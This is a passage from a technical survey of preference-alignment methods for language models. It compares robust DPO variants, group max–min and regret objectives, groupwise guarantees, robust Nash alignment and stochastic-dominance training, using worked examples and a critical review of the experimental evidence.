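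The developer can also fix the preferences within each known group and let only the group sizes vary. If any sizes are possible, the worst population consists entirely of the worst-off group. The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer groups users by age and a taste for detail is equally common at every age, changing the age mix doesn't change any win rate, so the guarantee holds for every population in the set. But it doesn't cover an increase in the share of users who prefer B within each age group.

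Jian and Yang respond to this weakness by combining three sets. The first covers changes in group shares, the second covers changes in the prompts within each group, and the third covers changes in the labels people give to the same pair of responses. Each set has its own radius, so a developer can be cautious about one kind of change without being cautious about the others.

### Changes in users and changes in data

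Ambiguity sets in machine learning papers often surround the distribution of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Xu and colleagues define both a KL and a Wasserstein set and minimise the worst-case DPO loss over each. Such a set does not separate changes in who the users are from changes in what they ask. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation set around the data, but addresses changes in the prompts. Being robust to new questions from the same people does not make a model robust to new people, even if they ask the same questions.

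*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does the opposite and allows only the preferences to change, treating the prompts and responses as reliable. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about the prompts and responses but is unlikely to resolve it for preferences. Whether more data would reduce the uncertainty also matters when choosing a radius. A developer with one label from each of 1,000 annotators chosen at random from a pool can estimate the share of the pool who prefer A to within about three percentage points, and can shrink that margin by hiring more. Hiring more annotators from the same pool doesn't reduce any systematic difference between the annotators and the users.

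A low worst-case DPO loss doesn't guarantee any particular win rate either. The loss measures how well the single reward represented by the policy fits the comparisons. Even a perfectly trained policy can lose to some opponent most of the time, as in the earlier example where the response with the highest Borda score won only 6% of comparisons with the majority's favourite.

### The price of a set that is too large

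A larger ambiguity set protects against more populations, but usually worsens the result for the developer's actual population. The table shows this for the example population, where only the group sizes can change. Each figure is the lowest win rate against any opponent, and identical responses count as half a win.

| Policy | Annotators' population (55–45) | Shares change by up to 15 points | Any mix of the two groups |
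|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| A two thirds of the time, otherwise B | 48.3% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| Coin toss between A and B | 47.5% | 40% | 25% |

Each policy is the best for one of the three sets. If the shares can change by up to 15 points, no policy guarantees more than 43.3%, because the opponent can exploit uncertainty about which group is larger. In that case the coin toss, which is designed for any mix, guarantees no more than "always A".

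In this example, a developer who prepares for any mix of users gives up only 2.5 points if the mix stays the same. The loss is much larger when annotators largely agree. If 95% of them preferred A to B, the coin toss would win only 27.5% of the time against "always A".

A set that is too large can also stop a model from learning. In Jian and Yang's set for labels, a share $\rho$ of the labels for each comparison may turn out to be the other way round. If $M$ is the reward gap between the winner and the loser, the worst-case loss is

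$$\log\big(1+e^{-M}\big)+\rho\,\max(M,0).$$

When $\rho=0$, a single label pushes the gap up without limit. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 50%, the best gap is finite and equals $\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.9 for $\rho=5\%$ and 1.4 for $\rho=20\%$. At $\rho=50\%$ and above, the best gap is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

That threshold applies when all the labels for a pair agree. When annotators disagree, a much smaller radius has the same effect. For a 55–45 split, averaging the worst-case loss over both labels gives a predicted share of $0.55(1-\rho)$ for the majority's choice, as long as this is above one half. Once $\rho$ reaches 9.1%, the model predicts an even split, even though the same radius would only slightly reduce its confidence in a unanimous preference.

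### A separate promise to each group

The policies described so far give every user the same distribution of responses, so a change that suits one group can harm another. Brodkey and colleagues let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), provides two guarantees for every group on a list that the developer chooses in advance.

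The policy has two guarantees for each group. First, no opponent that treats all the group's members alike wins much more than half of its comparisons with the policy within that group. The second guarantee is about average utility and assumes that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With enough data, each group gets at least a fraction $\ell/L$ of the average utility it would get from the best single policy *for that group*. This fraction is 39% at $\beta=5$, and a Nash policy guarantees it only for the population as a whole. Both guarantees compare the policy only with opponents within the same KL limit.

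Groups can overlap. A user over 55 who lives in a city belongs to two groups, and policies trained separately for each group could produce different responses for that user. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would avoid this, but 20 groups can form over a million combinations. GLHF instead trains one policy per group and mixes the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, using weights learned during training.

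The developer must know each user's groups during training and when the model is in use, and every user must belong to at least one group. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that services with accounts could infer the groups from users' settings, custom instructions or stored memories. The method doesn't require the sizes of the groups, and one comparison per annotator is enough.

But this guarantee may require many annotators. Suppose there are ten possible responses to a prompt, 20 groups and no KL limit. For a group that makes up a fifth of the population, the published bound requires about 4.2 million comparisons on that prompt to ensure, with 95% confidence, a win rate of at least 45% against any fixed opponent. Doubling the number of groups raises the required number of comparisons by about a tenth, while halving the group's share doubles it. The constants come from a worst-case proof,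 so fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

How much a group gains depends on how similar its members' preferences are. If they all share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the guaranteed fraction approaches 100% instead of 39%. If the developer could group the example population by taste, one group would get A and the other B. Grouping by age wouldn't help if the mix of tastes were the same at every age, because giving everyone A would then meet the promise about win rates for every group.

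The groupwise guarantee also provides some distributional robustness, although Brodkey and colleagues assume that the annotators come from the same population as the users. If the groups don't overlap and only their sizes change, the guarantee still holds within each group, and averaging over the groups, weighted by their new sizes, gives the same guarantee for the new population. This doesn't work if a group's annotators are unrepresentative of its users. If the annotators over 55 are unusually comfortable with computers, for example, the guarantee for that group covers people like them rather than users over 55 in general.

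When groups overlap, a utility guarantee that holds for each group may not hold for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user, who all value one response at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. If a policy gives the good response only to the second kind, each group gets half of the best possible utility, but the population gets only a third, because the second kind belongs to both groups. A developer can avoid this by adding a group that contains everyone to the list of groups.

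The guarantee is also relative to the best average utility that a single policy could give the group. If the members disagree so much that this best average is 0.3, the guarantee at $\beta=5$ is only about 0.12. Brodkey and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that sets an absolute minimum utility for protected groups. An absolute minimum is easier to interpret if the goal is to avoid serving anyone badly, but the developer has to choose a level that a single policy can reach for all the groups at once.

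## Do training methods that protect the worst-off group work?

GLHF gives different groups different responses, so it can provide a separate guarantee for each group. Many developers want one policy for everyone, and several training methods are designed to improve that policy for whoever it serves worst. Some protect groups of users, some protect the population average after preferences shift, and one is meant to improve the policy for every user. The results so far are encouraging, but the tests are small and mostly use simulated users.

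### Raising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to score higher on that group's reward model. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the common practice of summing several rewards with fixed weights. The max–min problem also sums the rewards, but it uses the least favourable weights, which do not depend on group size.

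If the developer doesn't know the groups, an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm can infer them. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains all of that person's answers, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. The data must show which answers came from the same person, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

Suppose every user in the example population gets a reward of 1 from their favourite of A and B, and 0 from the other. Without a KL penalty, the max–min policy chooses A or B with equal probability, which lowers the share of users who get their favourite from 55% to 50%.

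Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, which wrote film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, whereas the max–min policy produced short, positive ones. Neither group cared about the other's criterion, so one response could satisfy both. The test shows that training with a single reward can leave a minority's wish unmet even when nobody opposes it, but it doesn't show how well the max–min method handles conflicting wishes.

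The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three datasets with two groups each. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a description of their preferences. The EM algorithm put all users in the right group by its fourth round. Grouping users correctly is probably much easier with simulated users than with real people, whose tastes also vary within groups.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the win rates. The last column is for a single reward model trained on ten times as many users from the first group as from the second.

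| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

When the second group was a small minority, training on a single reward made the model worse for that group than no preference training. The cause was the reward model, which predicted only 42% of the minority's choices correctly on P1, worse than guessing.

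The max–min policy did better for both groups on every dataset, so there is no sign that it lowers the average. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training their group reward models on equal numbers of users from each group, which makes the middle column the fairer comparison. In that comparison the max–min policy leads by 0.8 to 8 points, but each win rate is based on only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points. The consistent lead suggests that the max–min objective helps, but the experiment is too small to establish how much it adds beyond balancing the data.

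### Telling the model which group is asking

Also in 2024, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same idea to DPO. Their method needs no reward models, but the developer must know each annotator's group. It minimises the loss of the group that the policy fits worst:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g),$$

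where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. During training, each group has a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, so the policy learns more from groups it has fitted badly. The algorithm also corrects for the amount of data from each group.

The prompt describes the user's group, so the policy can give A to users who like detail and B to the others. The groups therefore compete mainly for the model's limited capacity to learn, not over which response everyone gets. If the prompt left out the group, the two groups in the example would push the relative probability of A and B in opposite directions, and leaving it unchanged would give the lowest worst-group loss.

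Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on real survey data from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and religion. They used data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They compared ordinary IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, with a group-robust version. The group-robust version had a lower worst-country loss and ordered more answer pairs correctly for the worst-fitted country. It also narrowed the gap between countries.

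Before preference training began, the model was already less accurate on the two countries that had the highest losses. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the base model. Giving every country the same amount of data would not have fixed such a problem. In their simulations, when groups differed in difficulty as well as amount of data, weighting them by loss worked better than weighting them only by amount of data.

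Among the group experiments, only this data records real people's opinions, but turning it into training data removed the disagreement within each country. The preferred answer was always the country's most common one, whether 40% or 95% of people had chosen it. A model could therefore achieve perfect accuracy for every country and still give answers that most people in some of them did not choose.

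Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that these methods often improve performance for the worst-off group but reduce it on average or for the best-off group. They also expect little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to fit.

### Worst-case reward or worst-case regret?

A group can have a low reward because the policy serves it badly or because its members are hard to please. *Regret* separates these cases by comparing the policy with the best that the group could have had:

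$$\mathrm{Regret}_u(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big].$$

Suppose users who like detail value response A at 10 and response B at 6, while the others value A at 1 and B at 3.

| Policy | Reward of users who like detail | Reward of the others | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Always B | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| A two thirds of the time, otherwise B | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

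"Always B" gives the highest minimum reward, because the second group has the lower reward under every policy. The first group loses 4 units so that the second can gain 2. Minimising the largest regret gives the mixture in the last row. When two groups want opposite responses, this method gives each response a probability proportional to how much its supporters would lose without it.

Regret also suits comparison data better than reward does, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves its regret unchanged. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so we can add 8 to both of the second group's values without changing any of its predicted choices. But the policy with the highest minimum reward then gives A 83% of the time. The result of max–min training therefore depends on a constant that the data cannot determine and the developer has to choose, for instance by setting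 each group's average reward under the reference model to zero.

Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, so a group gets less protection when its annotators answer more erratically. If such answers halve the second group's fitted reward gap, the policy gives A 80% of the time instead of 67%.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an EM version of DPO to train a separate language model for each annotator type they infer. A second algorithm then combines these models into one policy, aiming to minimise the largest regret of any type.

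The protection applies to inferred types, which may not match the real ones. In the simulation described earlier, the algorithm assigned users with opposite personalities to the right type only 58.4% of the time, even with three-way choices. Suppose it sorts two equal-sized groups that want opposite responses with the same accuracy. A policy that always gives the first group's preferred response satisfies everyone in that group and nobody in the other, but it appears to satisfy 58% of one inferred type and 42% of the other.

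*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares reward and regret in a setting without user groups, where the worst case is an error in a single reward model. Suppose the model gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and the errors in the two rewards can total up to 2. Maximising the worst-case reward means giving each response half the time, which ignores the model's ranking. Minimising the worst-case regret means giving the first response 75% of the time.

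In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. The regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.79 for the method that maximises worst-case reward. Maximising worst-case reward therefore did worse than PPO, which has no worst-case protection. The experiments do not show that the same would happen with groups of users, but they are a reason to prefer the regret method when the developer is unsure of the rewards.

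### Preparing for a shift in preferences

Other methods don't use groups and instead protect against changes in the distribution of comparisons. Xu and colleagues developed two versions of DPO that approximately minimise the worst-case loss over the ambiguity sets described earlier. Wasserstein DPO adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when a comparison changes slightly. KL DPO gives each comparison a weight that depends on its loss $\ell_i$:

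$$w_i\;\propto\;e^{\ell_i/\tau}.$$

A smaller $\tau$ concentrates training on the comparisons the policy fits worst. These may come from a minority with different preferences or from annotators who made mistakes, and the formula treats both alike.

The effect can be large. If all the comparisons concern A and B, and the policy fits the weighted data exactly, its implied odds in favour of A are the observed odds raised to the power $\tau/(1+\tau)$. This is an original calculation for a single pair, and real training only approximates it. At $\tau=0.1$, one of the values Xu and colleagues used, a 55–45 split becomes 50.5–49.5. A 95–5 split becomes 57–43, even if the 5% are all labelling mistakes.

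One experiment used GPT-2 and a classifier that scored text for different emotions. The model was trained on preferences mainly for fear, then evaluated on preferences that shifted gradually towards anger. The results showed the trade-off that the theory predicts. Ordinary DPO did best when the preferences matched the training data but got worse as they shifted, while both robust versions remained stable.

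In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, as scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. The robust versions beat DPO on all five qualities tested, including ones absent from training. In a third experiment, they trained Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KL DPO with $\tau=0.01$ raised the score on a test of instruction following from 62% to 75% and on a mathematics test from 3% to 22%, but lowered it on a test of multistep reasoning from 44% to 36%.

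Benchmarks with correct answers don't measure whether a model suits people with different tastes. Improvement on nearly every measure suggests that part of the benefit came from less overfitting rather than protection against a particular shift. All the preferences came from reward models, so the experiments don't show which real users would benefit.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, criticise earlier robust versions of DPO for needing too much data and ignoring differences between users. Xu and colleagues had proved that the estimation error of these earlier methods shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for the same methods, so halving the error takes only four times as much. They also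 present a new method that outperformed the earlier ones on two of the same tests and on HH-RLHF. The faster rate weakens the objection about data, but it doesn't show whose preferences a method protects.

### A Nash policy for uncertain preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, extend the worst-case approach to Nash policies. Here the opponent chooses both a policy $\pi'$ and a pairwise preference matrix $P$ from an ambiguity set. Without the KL penalties, the objective is

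$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

The set contains every matrix whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over all pairs, is at most $\rho$. If the true matrix is in the set, the result is a lower bound on the policy's win rate against any opponent.

A small radius can matter when majorities are narrow. If the example has only A and B, a radius of 0.02 allows A's share to be anywhere between 45% and 65%. "Always A" then guarantees a win rate of only 45%, while the best policy gives A 75% of the time and guarantees 46.3%. This policy hedges against errors in the estimated share, and the minority benefits only because the allowed range includes populations in which it is the majority.

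The exact problem is hard to solve because the opponent's best response and the worst matrix depend on each other. Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed limit on $P$ with a penalty for moving away from the estimate. This produces a game with four players, which choose the policy, the opponent, the matrix and the size of the penalty. Their algorithm's average solution approaches the solution of this new game.

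They prove that the new game overstates the worst-case value by at most an amount that the developer can make as small as desired. It may understate that value by up to $\rho$ times the lowest permitted price. But their convergence proof requires this price to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is now the strength of the KL penalty. With $\rho=0.02$ and $\tau=0.1$, the general bound on this error is therefore at least 5 points, more than the hedge gained in the example. The error disappears under an additional condition.

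Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with Nash-MD, a standard way to train a Nash policy. On small games with known payoffs, their method had a better worst-case value for every prompt. In a test with film reviews and different annotator groups, it beat Nash-MD in most cases when they altered the preferences. Language-model judges preferred its summaries in five of six set-ups. Ahmed and colleagues say the experiments illustrate the method and do not verify any guarantee.

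### Can a policy improve for everyone at once?

All the methods so far let some users lose if others gain enough. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, look for changes that make no user worse off. Their method, SDPO, uses a criterion called *stochastic dominance*. A new policy $\pi$ dominates the old policy $\pi_0$ for user $j$ if, for every $t$, it is at least as likely to give one of that user's top $t$ responses:

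$$\sum_{y\,\in\,\mathrm{top}_t(j)}\pi(y)\;\ge\;\sum_{y\,\in\,\mathrm{top}_t(j)}\pi_0(y).$$

The user's average utility then can't fall, whatever utilities underlie the ranking. If this holds for every user, no measure of social welfare that rises with individual utilities can fall. Unlike with methods based on reward or regret, the developer doesn't have to decide how to compare different users' utilities.

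SDPO moves probability from one response to another only if all users agree that the second is at least as good. It samples several responses and goes through the users in random order. For each user, it moves probability to their best response from any responses that everyone ranks lower. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

The example population shows how restrictive this is. Everyone prefers B to C, so the method can replace C with B. But it can't lower the probability of A, because 55% of users rank A first, or raise it, because the other 45% rank A last. If the starting policy gives each response a third of the time, the best result is A one third of the time and B two thirds. If the starting policy always gives C, the result is "always B", and if it always gives A, nothing changes.

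More generally, a response can't lose probability if it is anyone's favourite, and can't gain probability if anyone ranks it last. In the population with circular preferences, each of the three responses is one user's favourite and another's last choice, so no change is possible from any starting point. With millions of users, everyone would probably agree on few pairs of responses. The claim to improve the policy for all users is therefore correct in the sense that nobody loses, but many users may gain nothing. Requiring that nobody loses also favours the starting policy, because users who already benefit from it can block any change.

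Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on a simple simulated task in which a robot moves from a starting point to a goal. Both simulated users preferred short paths, but one also wanted to avoid certain regions. The rewards in the table are gains over the starting policy, in standard deviations.

| Method | Gain for user 1 | Gain for user 2 | Gain in average welfare | Win rate for user 1 | Win rate for user 2 |
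|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| Self-play | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| SDPO | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 69.2% | 72.1% |

SDPO was the only method that improved the outcome for both users, but its gain in average welfare was about 38% smaller than self-play's. SDPO's average win rate was slightly higher, at 70.7% compared with 68.7%, because self-play's large gains for user 1 add little to its win rate.

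This is one of the few experiments to report a win rate for each user, and it supports the basic idea. But it had only two users, and they agreed about path length, so it was possible to improve results for both. Farajzadeh and colleagues did not train a language model.

### Bad outcomes for whom?

A policy's average win rate can also hide rare but very bad outcomes. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average in the Nash game with a *risk measure*, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

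The developer can apply the risk measure to prompts, the policy's responses, groups of annotators, or the opponent's responses. Horwitz and colleagues focus on the opponent's responses and prove that a single policy can still train against itself, even though the risk measure makes the game harder to analyse.

This choice determines who benefits. In the example, suppose the opponent gives A, B and C equally often and ties count as half a win.

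| Policy | Average win rate | Worst case over the opponent's responses | Worst case over the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 53.3% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Always B | 65% | 45% | 50% |

A developer should choose A to avoid the worst case over the opponent's responses, or B to avoid the worst case over groups. Avoiding the worst case over the opponent's responses can't protect a minority, because the win rate against each response is already an average over all users.

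Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results against different opponents and in categories of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant loss in the preference win rate. This is evidence that the method can reduce failures on some kinds of prompt without lowering the average. Because the categories describe the content of prompts rather than who is asking, the results aren't evidence that the method protects the users the policy serves worst. The version with risk over annotator groups is closer to that goal, but Horwitz and colleagues treat it as an extension.

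### How good is the evidence?

The next table summarises the experiments that bear most directly on differences between users.

| Source | What the researchers trained | Whose preferences | Who judged | What they measured for each group or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Tulu2-7B | Two groups at a time, played by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Win rate for each group |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Gemma-2B | People in five countries, reduced to the most common answers | The same survey | Loss and accuracy for each country |
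| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama models | Reward models | Reward models and benchmarks | Nothing, as there were no groups |
| Farajzadeh and colleagues | A simulated robot | Two simulated users | The same two users | Win rate for each user |

People did not compare the trained model's responses with another model's in any of these experiments. No experiment measured win rates for individual human users, so we don't know whether most members of a group benefited when the group's result improved. When GPT-4 both simulates the annotators and judges the result, the experiment tests only whether the model learned GPT-4's idea of what a group prefers.

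The small number of groups also makes a compromise easier to find. With two groups, the developer can do it by adjusting a single probability. It is much harder with ten groups because, as noted earlier, ten groups with different favourites can't all get their favourite more than 10% of the time.

A more convincing test would train a max–min policy and an ordinary policy on the same balanced data, from a dataset such as Community Alignment, then ask people who were not in the training data to compare each policy with a third model. Chakraborty and colleagues used 50 prompts, but detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in one group's win rate would take about 1,600 comparisons for each policy in that group, assuming independent judgements, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

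### Can a small or noisy group dictate the policy?

The usual objection to worst-group training is that it ignores group size. Suppose 99% of users prefer A, 1% prefer B, and both groups care equally. Always choosing A gives 99% of users their favourite. The max–min policy chooses A or B with equal probability, so on average only half of all users get theirs.

Small groups also have noisier data. If 20 groups all have a true win rate of 50% and the developer measures each with 50 comparisons, the lowest measured win rate will be about 37% on average. Training would then focus on a group whose measured win rate was low only by chance. Jian and Yang prove a bound for their method in which the error depends on the amount of data from the smallest group, so collecting more data from the other groups doesn't improve the bound.

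Noise within a group causes a different problem for methods that minimise the highest group loss. Suppose one group prefers a response 90% of the time, while another answers at random. The lowest possible loss is 0.33 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. A model that predicts an even split for everyone has a loss of 0.69 on both, so learning the first group's preference cannot lower the maximum. An untrained model can therefore meet the objective, and training shifts weight towards the second group, which has no consistent preference to learn.

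Developers have several ways to respond:

- **Measure the avoidable loss.** Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss stops a noisy group from dominating. But the developer has to estimate that loss, which may require asking the same people the same questions again.
- **Limit the weights.** Jian and Yang do this through the radius of their set for group shares. With a limit of 10 points, the 1% minority could have a weight of at most 11%.
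- **Balance the worst group against the average.** Ramesh and colleagues propose a parameter for this, but leave open how to set it.
- **Collect more data from small groups.** This reduces sampling error, though not disagreement within a group.
- **Give the groups different responses.** If the policy knows who is asking, the minority can have B without taking A away from anyone.

Limiting the group weights, or balancing the mean reward against the lowest group's reward, may leave a small group with no protection. If the minority's weight is capped at 11%, the best policy in the 99–1 example is still "always A". If the developer instead maximises a weighted average of the mean reward and the lowest group's reward, the best policy remains "always A" until the lowest group's reward has a weight of about 49%, then jumps to the coin toss. A KL penalty would make the change smoother, but the developer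 would still have to decide how far the mean reward may fall to protect the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues base their method on the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the lowest individual utility. A defender of that principle could reply that a group's small size is no reason to neglect it, since the method is meant to protect small groups. The reply is persuasive when the minority has much more to lose. If response A is slightly more pleasant for 99% of users but gives the remaining 1% dangerous advice, most people would accept a less pleasant answer for everyone. The reply is much less persuasive when the groups differ only in the style they prefer.

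A developer who knows how much each group stands to lose can use regret to distinguish these cases. If the minority would lose 50 times as much from A as the majority would from B, the policy with the lowest maximum regret gives A 2% of the time. If both would lose the same amount, it gives each response half the time, regardless of how much larger the majority is.
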